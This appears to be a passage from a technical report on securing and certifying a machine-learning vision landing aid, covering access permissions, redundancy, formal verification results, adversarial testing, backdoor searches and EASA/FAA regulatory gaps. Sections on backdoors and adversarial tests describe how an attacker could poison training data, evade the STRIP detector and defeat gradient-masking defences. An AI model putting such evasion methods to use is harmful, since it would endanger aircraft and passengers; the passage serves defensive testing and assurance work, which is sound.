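The table sets fixed permissions for the partition that contains the vision program. "Invalid" means that the advisory version removes the position and shows a warning, while the autopilot version switches to its recovery function.

| Action | Permission | Rate or limit | After a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read camera images | Authenticated images only | 20 a second; none older than 150 ms | Discard the image; mark the aid invalid if failures persist |
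| Read inertial attitude | Authenticated data only | 50 messages a second | Use the last value for 100 ms, then mark the aid invalid |
| Read weights, constants and runway data | Signed files, read-only | Weights and constants at start-up; runway data once per approach | Keep the aid off |
| Read the radio altimeter | None | Zero | Block the attempt and mark the aid invalid |
| Write position estimates | To the safety monitor only | One per image, 20 a second | Drop extra messages; mark the aid invalid after 150 ms without one |
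| Write to the display or autopilot directly | None | Zero | Block the attempt and mark the aid invalid |
| Write maintenance records | To the log only | One entry a second | Drop extra entries and count them |
| Command a change in descent | Autopilot version only, through the monitor and switch | 20 requests a second; at most 1 m/s from the normal rate | Cut the request to the limit; mark the aid invalid if this persists |
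| Load software, change mode or silence an alarm | None | Zero | Block the attempt, mark the aid invalid and keep it off until inspection |

The vision program is barred from reading the altimeter, even though the extra data could make the position estimate more accurate. With that data, a compromised vision program could detect when the aircraft had descended below 60 metres and keep its false height just inside the monitor's limit.

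Several kinds of violation lead to the aid being removed even though the operating system has already blocked the forbidden action. For example, the approved program never needs to write directly to the autopilot, so an attempt to do so suggests a serious fault or an intrusion. A loose connector can cause late images, so for these the policy is to wait and see whether the problem persists.

The monitor belongs in its own partition and must receive data that the vision program has not processed. Fenn and colleagues warn against placing it inside the boundary of the complex function, where it would use the same preprocessed data as the model. A wrong scaling constant could then cause errors in both the model and the monitor.

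### When agreement between two sources counts

Two sources that agree provide strong evidence only if the same cause is unlikely to mislead both. Safety engineers often use a factor β for the share of one channel's failures that also affect the other. If each channel fails with probability *q*, and *q* and β are small, then

P(both fail) ≈ β*q* + *q*²

With *q* = 0.001 and β = 5%, the probability that both channels fail together is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the figure for independent channels. This estimate works for accidental faults with a long record. Against an attacker, β can reach 100%, because one painted runway may mislead two cameras every time.

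Identical copies are the weakest form of redundancy because they share the same software faults. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites experience with digital controls in the nuclear industry, where such faults are the main concern for shared failures and the usual defence is to use different designs. For machine learning, a different design also needs different training data, labels and starting weights.

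| Pair | What could mislead both | What agreement supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two cameras with copies of one model | Deceptive scene; poisoned training data | Mainly that neither camera nor computer has broken |
| One camera with two separately trained models | False video; painted runway | Some protection against a pattern designed for one model |
| Visible-light and infrared cameras | False runway visible in both; shared labels | Some protection against paint or prints |
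| Camera and radio altimeter | Coordinated attack; unexpected ground profile | Height, but not sideways position |
| Camera and satellite receiver | Coordinated visual and radio deception | Position, if nobody is spoofing the satellite signals |

An altimeter gives the monitor a better check against deception than the model's own camera, even if the altimeter is less precise, because the attacker has to interfere with a different kind of signal. A monitor that shares the camera sees the same false scene as the model. Sharing may well be the right choice for catching accidental errors, though, because the camera may be the better sensor. Jha and colleagues, whose work Fenn and colleagues cite, expect a monitor's separate sensors to be worse than those of the main system.

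Even the altimeter loses much of its value if its data pass through a computer that the attacker controls. For each pair of sources, the team should trace both paths from the outside world to the comparison and look for any single action that changes both results. If the team finds such an action, the pair counts as a single source for that attack.

### The crew as a fallback

F3269 allows a person to serve as a recovery function. In an example from Nagarajan and colleagues, an automatic recovery function is the first backup for a machine-learning autopilot, and the pilot is the second. The pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls directly.

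The standard also requires a recovery function to be available when the monitor selects it, which is hard to guarantee if the recovery depends on a pilot. If a pilot needs five seconds (an assumed figure) to notice an alert, understand it and act, an aircraft on a normal approach sinks 18.5 metres in that time. This leaves room for a go-around from 60 metres up, but almost none from 20 metres. At low height, the autopilot version should therefore start its automatic recovery without waiting for the crew, who can still take over if the recovery fails.

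Crews can also notice errors that the monitors miss. In clear weather, a pilot may recognise that the aid has chosen a runway painted on a field. A 10-metre height error is much harder to see, since from 500 metres away it changes the viewing angle by only about one degree. In cloud, the pilot has only the instruments, which the same attack may also affect. Three false alarms a week would make the pilot's check even less reliable, because pilots may learn to dismiss the warning.

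This fallback may not be available with the advanced automation that EASA calls Level 3. A remote pilot would depend on a data link that an attacker could jam. An unsupervised aircraft would need a second automatic recovery function in case the first failed.

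## Testing the model and its security controls

The landing aid now has signatures, authentication tags, monitors and fixed permissions, and its developers must show that they work. The evidence has to settle three separate questions:

- **Does each control meet its requirement?** Requirement-based tests check this.
- **Can an attacker get round the control?** Fuzzing, penetration testing and similar work look for a way. DO-356A calls this refutation.
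- **Does the model withstand manipulated inputs?** Adversarial tests, formal verification and backdoor searches address this.

A good result on one question provides little evidence about the others. For example, a program that checks model packages might reject every altered file in its test procedure but still check the first weights file and load the second when a package contains two with the same name. Fixing that flaw would not change how the network responds to a pattern painted beside the runway.

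### Requirement-based tests

A requirement-based test turns a written requirement into inputs and an expected result. To test the rule that the vision computer discards images older than 150 milliseconds, testers send images 149, 150 and 151 milliseconds old. To test the access policy, they run a test program in the vision partition that attempts each forbidden action, such as reading the radio altimeter. The operating system must block each attempt, and the aid must mark itself invalid.

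EASA expects developers to test the machine-learning constituent against its requirements, both on the target computer and inside its subsystem with representative connections to the sensors. Results from a desktop computer are not enough, because converting the model to run on the target computer can change its outputs.

EASA also wants the performance evaluation to cover every pair of parameters in the operational design domain. Suppose the landing aid's domain has ten parameters, such as sun angle and runway width, each divided into five bands. There are 45 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 combinations in total. Covering every combination of all ten parameters would take 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, tests. Pair coverage is feasible, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is low, the surface is wet and the runway is narrow.

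### Refutation

Requirement-based tests find only problems that a written requirement covers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that DO-178C, the software standard, treats testing as only one part of verification because tests cannot show that errors are absent. Refutation goes beyond these tests by looking for evidence that a security measure fails. It replaces exhaustive testing, which is impossible when a single 32-byte field has 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

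**Fuzzing** feeds a program large numbers of malformed inputs and checks for crashes, hangs and invalid files that the program accepts. Suppose a flaw in the package reader appears only when a four-byte field holds one particular value. Random inputs would take 4.3 billion attempts on average to find it, or five days at 10,000 a second. A fuzzer that can detect when each byte matches needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts.

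Fuzzing with random files can give false reassurance, because almost all of them fail the signature check and never reach the code behind it. Testers should fuzz the code that reads a package before the check, then sign malformed files with a test key to reach the rest. The neural network accepts any array of pixels and returns a number without crashing, so testers need another way to recognise failure there. One option is to flag any two nearly identical images that give very different heights.

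In **penetration testing**, testers try to achieve an attacker's goal using the access that a threat scenario assumes. For the landing aid, they might get a retired vision computer, a data loader and a week at the maintenance port, and try to load an old model or extract a key. The testers should not have designed the protection themselves.

The team should compare the effort the testers needed with the protection score. The autopilot design earned 26 illustrative points against the altered model file and needs 25. If the testers succeed with cheap equipment and the execution score falls from 9 to 6, the total falls to 23 and the design is no longer acceptable. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because the testers may have lacked skill or time, so the report should record what they tried and how long they spent.

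### Local robustness

A model is locally robust at an input *x* if small changes to *x* cause only small changes in the output. Precisely, for every input *x*′ within distance ε of *x*,

|*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)| ≤ δ

For the landing aid, ε might be one grey level in every pixel and δ might be one metre of height. Adversarial tests search for an *x*′ that breaks the rule, while formal verification tries to prove that none exists.

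Interval bounds are the simplest method of proof. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*a* − *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, each uncertain by ±0.1, then 2*a* lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and *b* between 0.4 and 0.6. The result of the subtraction therefore lies between 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 and 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. Both bounds are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. A verifier repeats this calculation for every neuron in a layer and passes the ranges to the next layer.

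The ranges soon become too wide. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2*a* + *b*), which lies between 2.2 and 2.8, and the next layer subtracts it from the first. Interval bounds give a result between −1.6 and −0.4, but the 2*a* terms cancel and leave −2*b*, which lies between −1.2 and −0.8. The interval is three times too wide because the calculation uses different values of *a* in the two neurons, 0.9 in one and 1.1 in the other. After many layers, the bounds may include a height error of 50 metres that the network could never produce.

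Better methods carry a formula for each neuron in terms of the inputs, so that such terms still cancel. But if the input to a ReLU neuron could be positive or negative, no single straight line describes its output. The verifier can use a loose bound that covers both cases or split the problem in two. With 30 such neurons, splitting could produce 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. Modern tools use branch and bound, which splits only where the loose bounds are inconclusive.

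An incomplete verifier answers "proved" or "unknown". A complete one will settle any question eventually, but perhaps not before the project ends.

Local robustness means that small changes to an image change the network's height estimate only slightly, but the estimate can still be wrong. If poisoned labels taught the network to add 10 metres to every height, for example, it could be perfectly robust and every estimate would be wrong. Each proof also covers only small changes to one image, and the next frame on an approach usually differs from that image by much more than one grey level.

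### Proofs about aviation networks

The early proofs were about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In 2017, Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method that could check properties such as whether a network ever advises a turn in a given range of situations. The benchmark from that work has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs. Four of its ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Some of these originally took days to check, and some checks never finished.

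Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three current tools solved all 186 of these problems, with a limit of about two minutes per problem. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Each result concerns a single piece of advice, so even a proof doesn't show that two aircraft will stay apart.

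The contest includes two other aviation problems. For the first, Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that estimate how long a component will last. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about them, including some that allowed sensor readings to shift by up to 40%. The second problem concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. To make the problem manageable, its creators joined the controller to a second network that generates runway images from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions. However, a proof about the combined network covers only images that the generator can produce, and these are unlikely to include a deceptive panel in a field.

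Results on real camera images are much weaker. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified a network that finds 23 points on a parked aircraft, from which software calculates the aircraft's position relative to the camera. They added people and vehicles to the images and asked whether the calculated position would stay within a set tolerance. The loosest tolerance allowed errors of 10 degrees in rotation, 4 metres in two directions and 20 metres in the third. At that setting, they proved this for 97% to 99.5% of images if the objects didn't overlap the aircraft. With tolerances ten times tighter, the share fell to 5% to 10%.

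The researchers also tested 100 random variations of each image. At the tightest setting with four added objects, 91% of images passed these tests but only 7% had a proof. About five images in six had neither a proof nor a known failure. Proof was harder when the objects overlapped the aircraft. With four overlapping objects, 52% of images had a proof at the loosest setting, although all of them passed the random tests. The proofs cover only blends of the clean image and the altered ones, so they do not cover the same vehicle parked somewhere else.

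Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, calculated bounds on how each pixel changes as a camera moves in front of a flat surface, and gave them to a verifier. Limiting only how much pixels can change describes camera movement badly, because a slight turn can switch a pixel at the edge of a runway marking from black to white. A limit loose enough to include that switch also allows many images that no camera would take.

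When tested on a network that judges whether the runway is visible, the method could certify only 16% of test images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of up to one degree. An aircraft at 70 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in 1.4 milliseconds. The network's developers had not trained it for robustness, so better training might improve these figures. The network may still judge uncertified images correctly, because the method's bounds include some impossible images.

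| Network | Size | What varies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 45 networks of 300 neurons | Positions and speeds of two aircraft | 186 of 186 settled: 139 proved, 47 false |
| Component life (Collins) | 60,000 to 262,000 parameters | Sensor readings | 62 of 62 settled: 45 proved, 17 false |
| Taxiing controller | 203,000 parameters | Four numbers that generate an image | 60 of 60 settled: 59 proved, 1 false |
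| Points on a parked aircraft | 657,000 parameters; 64 × 64 pixels | Added objects beside the aircraft | 97–99.5% proved at the loosest tolerance, 5–10% at the tightest |
| Runway visibility | One yes-or-no output | Camera shift of 10 cm; rotation of 1° | 16% proved; 1% proved |

Network size alone no longer explains why formal verification is difficult. In 2023, Durand, Dubois and Moss, in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, considered formal verifiers too slow and too restricted for realistic aerospace models. In the 2026 contest, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters. But on two vision transformers, a newer type of network, with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 properties within 100 seconds each. Those properties involved a perturbation of one grey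 level on 32-by-32-pixel images.

Analysing camera movement is slow even before the verifier starts. For images of that size, Durand, Gariel and colleagues needed an average of about 31 minutes on a laptop to calculate the pixel bounds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a 250,000-pixel image would take about five days.

Training for robustness makes proofs easier but can reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes of two grey levels classified 84% of clean images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66%. For a network of the same design trained for eight grey levels, the figures were 57% and 35%.

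Verification tools can be wrong too. Eight of the contest's 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample. Developers can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most proofs are harder to check. ACT, one of the tools, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's creators had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the contest was unlikely to expose a false proof. For safety evidence, developers should use two tools built on different methods and investigate every disagreement.

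None of these proofs covers a full-resolution network that estimates position during a landing. *LARD 2.0* reports that work on vision-based landing, including formal verification, typically relies on proprietary data or a single simulator, which makes the results hard to reproduce. EASA considers formal methods promising but currently limited to local evaluations. For the landing aid, formal methods are most useful for finding bad inputs and for proving properties of small parts, such as the program that compares two heights.

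### Adversarial tests

EASA's guidance calls for "adversarial" test cases, which do not come from the requirements but may still upset the model. Testers first fix the attacker's goal, access and limits. For the landing aid, the goal could be to add 10 metres to the height with full knowledge of the weights and a change of at most one grey level per pixel. Projected gradient descent, the usual method, repeats the step

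*x* ← clip(*x* + η · sign(∂*h*/∂*x*))

where *h* is the estimated height, η is the step size, and "clip" brings the image back within the permitted change. Testers run it from many random starting points, since one search may get stuck.

A failed search for counterexamples is weak evidence of safety. For one set of problems in the 2026 contest, the creators hid counterexamples from this kind of search. A simple tool that relied on projected gradient descent found none, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of the 60 properties.

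A defence can also make a model pass a robustness test while leaving it open to attack. Suppose preprocessing rounds every pixel to one of eight levels. The gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search for adversarial inputs stops immediately and the model appears robust. An attacker who knows about the rounding can treat it as a smooth function when calculating the gradient, then test the resulting input on the real system. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used techniques of this kind in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) to break six of nine recently published defences completely and one partly.

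The landing aid's testers should therefore design an attack for each defence. To test a monitor, they can use the alarm-avoiding search described earlier. If the defence adds random noise, the search should average over many noise samples.

EASA suggests adding successful attacks to the training data and retraining the model. Retraining often helps against similar attacks, even when the attacker knows about it, but testers need to keep some attack methods out of training so they can check the model against unfamiliar ones. They should also repeat the tests on the converted model in the vision computer, because EASA's guidance explicitly lists adversarial cases only for the trained model.

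### Searching for backdoors

STRIP, the image-blending check that EASA names as an example, measures the variation in a network's output as entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the network gives to category *i*. If blending leaves the network undecided between four categories, *H* is 2 bits. If a trigger forces the same confident answer on every blend, *H* is close to zero. Gao and colleagues, who introduced the method in *STRIP* (2019), reported that it missed fewer than 1% of inputs with triggers when they allowed false alarms on 1% of clean inputs. Their tests used small images.

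The landing aid outputs a height, so testers could measure the spread in metres instead. But STRIP would probably miss a backdoor that adds 10 metres to whatever the network would otherwise estimate, because the spread would stay almost unchanged.

An attacker who knows that the developers use STRIP can try to evade it. During poisoning, the attacker can include blended images that contain the trigger and give them varied labels, so the network learns to vary its output on blends. The attacker can also make the backdoor respond only when the trigger appears with a particular type of runway, since blending disturbs that combination.

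Running STRIP in flight would also take a lot of computing power. With 100 blends for each image and 20 images a second, the computer would have to run the network 2,000 times a second. It may be better to use STRIP after landing to check recorded images, which may contain a trigger that the ground testers never had.

Testers can also search for the trigger itself by looking for the smallest patch that adds 10 metres to the estimated height on nearly every test image. If a tiny patch works on the aid's network but not on one trained on other data, they have found either a backdoor or a serious weakness. An attacker who expects this search can spread the trigger across the whole image or use an ordinary-looking arrangement of lights.

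*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* studies the internal features of a runway network as a source of evidence, but notes that a deep network's decisions cannot yet be fully explained. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who controls training can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of input-output testing will reveal. If developers don't trust whoever trained a model, testing the finished model therefore cannot replace control over its training.

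The developers can at least measure how well their search finds backdoors. A separate group plants backdoors in 60 copies of the model, and the testers look for them without knowing the triggers. If they find all 60, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper 95% confidence limit of 5% on their miss rate. That limit applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, so the group should include some designed to evade the search.

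### What failure-free tests establish

The 3/*n* rule also shows how many ordinary tests a safety claim needs. If the aid fails on a fraction *p* of approaches, the chance of no failures in *n* independent approaches is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

To support a claim of at most 10⁻⁵ failures per approach, the developers need about 300,000 approaches without a failure. At three minutes each, this is 15,000 hours of flying. One failure raises the requirement to about 474,000 approaches. For an undetected runway, Durand, Dubois and Moss use an illustrative target of 10⁻⁴ per approach, which needs only about 30,000 approaches without a failure.

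The tests must be independent and representative. The 3,600 images from one landing approach do not count as 3,600 independent tests, because they show the same runway in the same weather. Repeating a test adds no new evidence, since a frozen model always gives the same response to an identical input, as Pai notes in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025). Durand, Dubois and Moss recommend that a separate quality or certification team keep the test set, so that developers cannot adjust the model to it.

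In simulation, a hundred computers running in real time could finish 300,000 approaches in just over six days, but the result then depends on how closely the simulator matches real cameras and weather. Sampling methods that concentrate on likely failures can reduce the number of runs further, though they still need a good estimate of how often each condition occurs in service.

Even a perfect result gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the input. Pai defines a model's failure probability as

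P(failure) = Σ *I*(*x*) P(*x*)

where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the model gets input *x* wrong and 0 otherwise, and P(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in normal use. Testing estimates this sum. An attacker replaces P(*x*) with a choice. Suppose the aid fails only in a situation that arises naturally on one approach in a million. It has a 74% chance of passing all 300,000 tests. Someone who finds that situation and can recreate it beside a runway can make the aid fail every time, so the relevant probability rises from one in a million to one.

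If a backdoor's trigger never occurs in normal use, P(*x*) is zero for every image that contains the trigger. Instead of more tests, the developers need evidence about how hard it is to find a harmful input, how hard it is to put it in front of the camera, and whether the monitors limit its effect.

### The landing aid's test matrix

The matrix below pairs each threat with a test. The pass criteria are illustrative and use limits from the design described earlier: an undetected height error of less than 6 metres, detection and switching within two seconds, and a maximum image age of 150 milliseconds. Testers should have the model's weights in every test because an attacker might have them.

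| Threat | Test | Pass criterion | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference positions in training data | Compare labels with a second, independent position reference on selected survey flights | Average height difference under 0.5 m | Accuracy of the other flights |
| Backdoor added during labelling | Search for 60 planted backdoors, then search the real model in the same way | Testers find all 60 and can explain every alarm in the real model | Absence of other kinds of trigger |
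| Backdoor in a downloaded network | Look for a small patch that adds 10 m; compare with a model built from different starting weights | No small patch works on only one model | Absence of spread-out triggers or ones that need a particular scene |
| Altered weights on the build machine | Change one weight in a trial build; attempt to break into both build machines | The comparison blocks every altered build; testers cannot control both machines in the agreed time | Safety against a better-resourced intruder |
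| Altered file on the airline server | Load old, altered and wrongly signed files; fuzz the package reader | The computer rejects every bad file and keeps the old model | Safety if someone steals the signing key; absence of flaws that the fuzzer never reached |
| Private copy from a second-hand computer | Try to extract weights and keys from a retired unit | Extraction takes at least the effort assumed in the protection score | Resistance to future extraction tools |
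| Deceptive object in the camera's view | Photograph panels and painted lines from the air, with plain panels for comparison | Height error stays under 6 m, or the monitor switches within 2 s | Safety against untried patterns, places and lighting |
| Scene full of runway-like shapes | Run images with up to 1,000 candidate runways on the target computer | A position arrives within 150 ms, or the aid marks itself invalid | Absence of other inputs that take longer |
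| Altered images on the video link | Replay, delay and modify images | The computer discards every altered, replayed or late image | Safety if the attacker controls the camera itself |
| Forged position on the data bus | Send false and replayed messages from another unit | None reaches the display or autopilot | Safety if the vision computer, with its valid key, sends the false position |
| Dazzled camera, then false ILS guidance | Combine both attacks in a flight simulator with real receivers | The aircraft stays within its path limit or goes around safely | Safety with other timings and signal strengths |
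| Poisoned recordings used for retraining | Slip staged images into the recordings before review | Reviewers remove them all, or retraining changes heights by less than 0.5 m | Safety against slow changes that resemble normal scenery |

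## Getting certification and keeping it valid

Every row of the test matrix leaves something unproved, so the authority has to judge the landing aid on several kinds of evidence together. The safety team shows how failures affect the aircraft, the software team shows that the conventional code meets its requirements, the machine-learning team measures the model's accuracy, and the security team assesses how hard an attack would be. The applicant must combine these results into one argument that the aircraft complies with the rules.

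### Joining the evidence

Most of the rules already exist. In Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, EASA considers its present specifications, including CS 25.1309 on system safety and CS 25.1319 on security, valid for AI-based systems. It expects no change to the certification rules for systems that only assist a pilot, such as the advisory version of the aid. But applicants lack an agreed way to show that a trained model complies.

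CS 25.1319 and the FAA's special conditions require protection from attack but leave the design to the applicant, so zero trust is optional. Calling the design "zero trust" earns no certification credit. The applicant therefore presents its partitions, authentication tags and narrow permissions as security measures against particular threat scenarios, and gives a security assurance level (SAL) and test results for each measure.

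One example is the claim that the aid will not overstate height by 10 metres or more near the ground without a warning. The safety team rates a breach of this claim as major in the advisory version. The machine-learning team supplies the spread of the model's errors, the software team shows that the height monitor works, and the security team shows that an attacker can't easily replace the model or the monitor. All four rely on the monitor's limit of just under 6 metres. If the software team raises the limit to 8 metres to reduce false alarms and doesn't tell the other teams, those teams' arguments will no longer match the system.

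A shared list of assumptions, each with a named owner, helps prevent this. Every test report should also include the hash of the signed manifest, so the authority can check that all four teams tested the same version.

The supplier of the vision computer can't complete this argument alone. According to the minutes of a joint meeting of EUROCAE and the American standards body RTCA (*EUROCAE WG-72 Meeting #83 / RTCA SC-216 Meeting #74 Joint Plenary*, 2025), EASA acknowledged that suppliers struggle to get credit for security measures in separately approved equipment because many of the objectives apply to the whole aircraft. EASA invited suppliers to propose ways to earn that credit.

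### Where the rules leave a gap

Applicants must protect a machine-learning system from attack. They have accepted methods for protecting its software, but none for showing that its training data was not poisoned or that its model withstands altered inputs.

The first issue of ED-324/ARP6983, the main standard for airborne machine learning, will probably not cover information security. According to August 2025 slides by SAE International and EUROCAE, Draft 7 excludes it. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen in service, and only up to design assurance level (DAL) C.

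In February 2024, the Aerospace Industries Association asked for the first issue to include security guidance. It warned that without it, applicants might be unable to show that their systems are secure, and authorities could not then certify them. It wanted the guidance to protect both the environment where developers train a model and the model on the aircraft. The drafting committee approved a security subgroup 17 months later, in July 2025. In August, the subgroup was still writing its charter and planning a gap analysis.

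There are practical reasons to leave security out of ED-324. The first SAE ballot had already drawn about 1,800 comments, and security has its own standards. Relying on those standards is reasonable for the vision computer's software, which DO-356A covers. It is less reasonable for the training images, because ED-324 addresses their quality but not their security, and the security standards were written for conventional systems.

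EUROCAE now lists a separate report on information security concerns for AI. Both this report and ED-324 are still drafts, due on 31 December 2026. The slides gave June 2026 as the target for ED-324, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter, so it could well be delayed again. Even if both documents appear on time, the security report will not be a standard that an applicant can comply with.

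EASA's rulemaking has a similar gap. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA describes it as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. Article 15 in that section requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. For aviation, Article 108 requires lawmakers to take these requirements into account when they write rules on AI safety components, but it doesn't make Article 15 a certification test for the landing aid.

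The proposal apparently does not cover attacks on models, since the December 2025 minutes record EASA's update that it "does not cover cybersecurity". EASA was considering how to adapt the security provisions, particularly for data sets. The minutes are brief notes of a spoken update, so an applicant should settle the point with EASA in writing, but other evidence is consistent with them. The proposal refers to the draft of ED-324, which excludes security, and none of the four themes in EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI framework is security. In the same summary, EASA does suggest asking applicants how they protected their data sets and how they will detect cyber threats in service. EASA clearly wants this evidence but hasn't specified how to produce it.

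A second proposal should apply the framework to each area of aviation. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* gave 2026 as the date for this second proposal, but EASA's September summary lists only the first one. EASA's terms of reference for the work include Part-IS, the EU's information security rules for aviation organisations, so some security duties for AI may eventually appear there. Outside aviation, Slovenski inštitut za standardizacijo's *prEN 18282* (2026) is a draft European standard on cybersecurity for AI systems. A landing-aid team could borrow methods from it, but would need EASA's agreement before relying on them.

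Until these documents are final, the most useful text is Issue 2 of the Concept Paper. Of its roughly 130 objectives, only IS-01, IS-02 and IS-03 are specifically about information security. Depending on the SAL, the applicant must meet each of these with independent checking, meet it without independent checking, or negotiate it with the authority. The Concept Paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can make its objectives part of a particular project.

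### Limits on criticality

Under Issue 2, EASA will initially accept only machine-learning constituents that contain no DAL A or B items, because methods for some of the most demanding objectives don't exist yet. EASA plans to revisit this limit when it has more experience.

The advisory version of the aid, at DAL C, is within the limit, but the autopilot version exceeds it, and changing the architecture doesn't solve the problem. Runtime assurance might in principle allow a DAL C model under DAL A supervision, but Issue 2 forbids reducing the assurance level of any item inside a machine-learning constituent. If the autopilot function requires DAL A, the model's items do too, and EASA won't accept them at that level.

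Proposed Issue 3 may loosen the rule against reductions. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on its opening chapters, describes a "net safety benefit" under which the required assurance level could drop by one step if the applicant shows that an AI system makes operations safer overall and an EASA board agrees. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so it would not help the autopilot version, but it might bring a DAL B function down to C.

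When EASA announced Proposed Issue 3, it did not say it would stop refusing DAL A and B. It still called the document "proposed" in September. Applicants should plan on the old limit until EASA confirms a new one.

| Document | Status | Security of the model | DAL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Excluded from Draft 7 | C in Draft 7 |
| EUROCAE report on AI security | Draft, due the same day | Main subject | Not applicable |
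| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in early 2026 | Not covered, according to the minutes | Not stated in EASA's summaries |
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Published March 2024; guidance only | Three objectives | C at first |
| Concept Paper Proposed Issue 3 | Comments closed 12 August 2026 | Security assessment for every application, according to mefby | No announced change |

### The FAA's approach

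The FAA also wants to start with low-risk uses. According to the Aerospace Industries Association's summary of the FAA's draft AI roadmap, designers must account for the possibility that the AI fails, including through improper learning. The draft did not specifically address cybersecurity.

EASA has published a long list of objectives in advance, but the FAA has so far worked more project by project. For example, the cruising-level function from Collins Aerospace has its own approved issue paper and is only DAL D. Such a paper can fit one design closely, but it gives the next applicant less guidance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a final report on research from 2021 to 2024, finds that it is still uncertain how to certify these functions with confidence.

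The first applicants will face much the same task in Europe and the United States. EASA expects to use special conditions and certification review items, which record what it and the applicant have agreed on a particular issue. The FAA uses special conditions and issue papers. The landing aid's developers should take the same evidence to both authorities early, since a data set that satisfies only one could require another season of survey flights.

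### What the applicant would submit

The table lists the main evidence for the advisory version. "Accepted" means authorities already recognise a method, though the applicant must still agree the details with them. "To be agreed" means the applicant must propose a method and get the authority's consent.

| Evidence | Content for the landing aid | Method |
|---|---|---|
| System safety assessment | Severities, failure rates and shared causes | Accepted |
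| Conventional software and electronics | Operating system, package reader, monitor and custom chips | Accepted: DO-178C and DO-254 |
| Security process | Plan, scope, threat scenarios and remaining risk | Accepted: ED-202A and ED-203A in Europe; project-specific in the US |
| Ordinary security controls | Signatures, secure start-up, access rules and attempts to defeat them | Accepted under the same standards |
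| Shortened authentication tags | Reasons why 38 bits are enough on ARINC 429 | To be agreed |
| Off-the-shelf parts | Vision processor, libraries and pre-trained network | To be agreed for security |
| Operational design domain and data sets | Coverage, label accuracy and independence of the test set | To be agreed, from Issue 2 or the ED-324 draft |
| Trained and converted model | Accuracy, robustness and comparison on the target computer | To be agreed, from the same documents |
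| Protection of training data | Edit records, audits and a second position reference | To be agreed: IS-01 to IS-03 set objectives only |
| Resistance to attacks on the model | Adversarial tests and backdoor searches, with pass criteria | To be agreed |
| Credit for runtime monitors | Share of the model's errors that they catch | To be agreed |
| Deceptive markings on the ground | Scenarios, aerial tests and the responsible team | To be agreed, because IUEI excludes them |
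| Crew cross-check | Simulator trials with false heights | Accepted for cockpit design in general; to be agreed for attacks |
| Instructions for airlines | Loading, keys, logs and incident response | Accepted: DO-355A/ED-204A |
| Monitoring and retraining plan | Thresholds, change categories and tests to repeat | To be agreed |

Off-the-shelf parts are on the list because there is no settled method for assessing their security, even in conventional systems. At the December 2025 meeting, EASA called guidance on this critical, since some applicants rely on a product's service history and others on Common Criteria, a general scheme for evaluating security products. Neither fits a pre-trained network well. For example, years of use in photo software are weak evidence that nobody planted a backdoor triggered by runway lights.

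The tools that build the model may also need qualification. Under the sensible rule in EASA's September summary, a tool may not need it if somebody independently checks all of its output, but does if a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output. For a program that crops training images, the answer could depend on whether anyone compares the results with the originals.

For each item "to be agreed", the applicant should bring a complete proposal to the first meetings. For training data, the proposal could name the attacker (a contractor with permission to edit labels), the check (a random audit of 3,000 images), the result that would stop the project (one unexplained label) and the limit of the evidence (if one image in 1,000 is bad, the audit has a 95% chance of including at least one). The authority can then ask for a larger sample before the audit begins. EASA encourages early,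 non-binding technical discussions for this reason.

### Duties after entry into service

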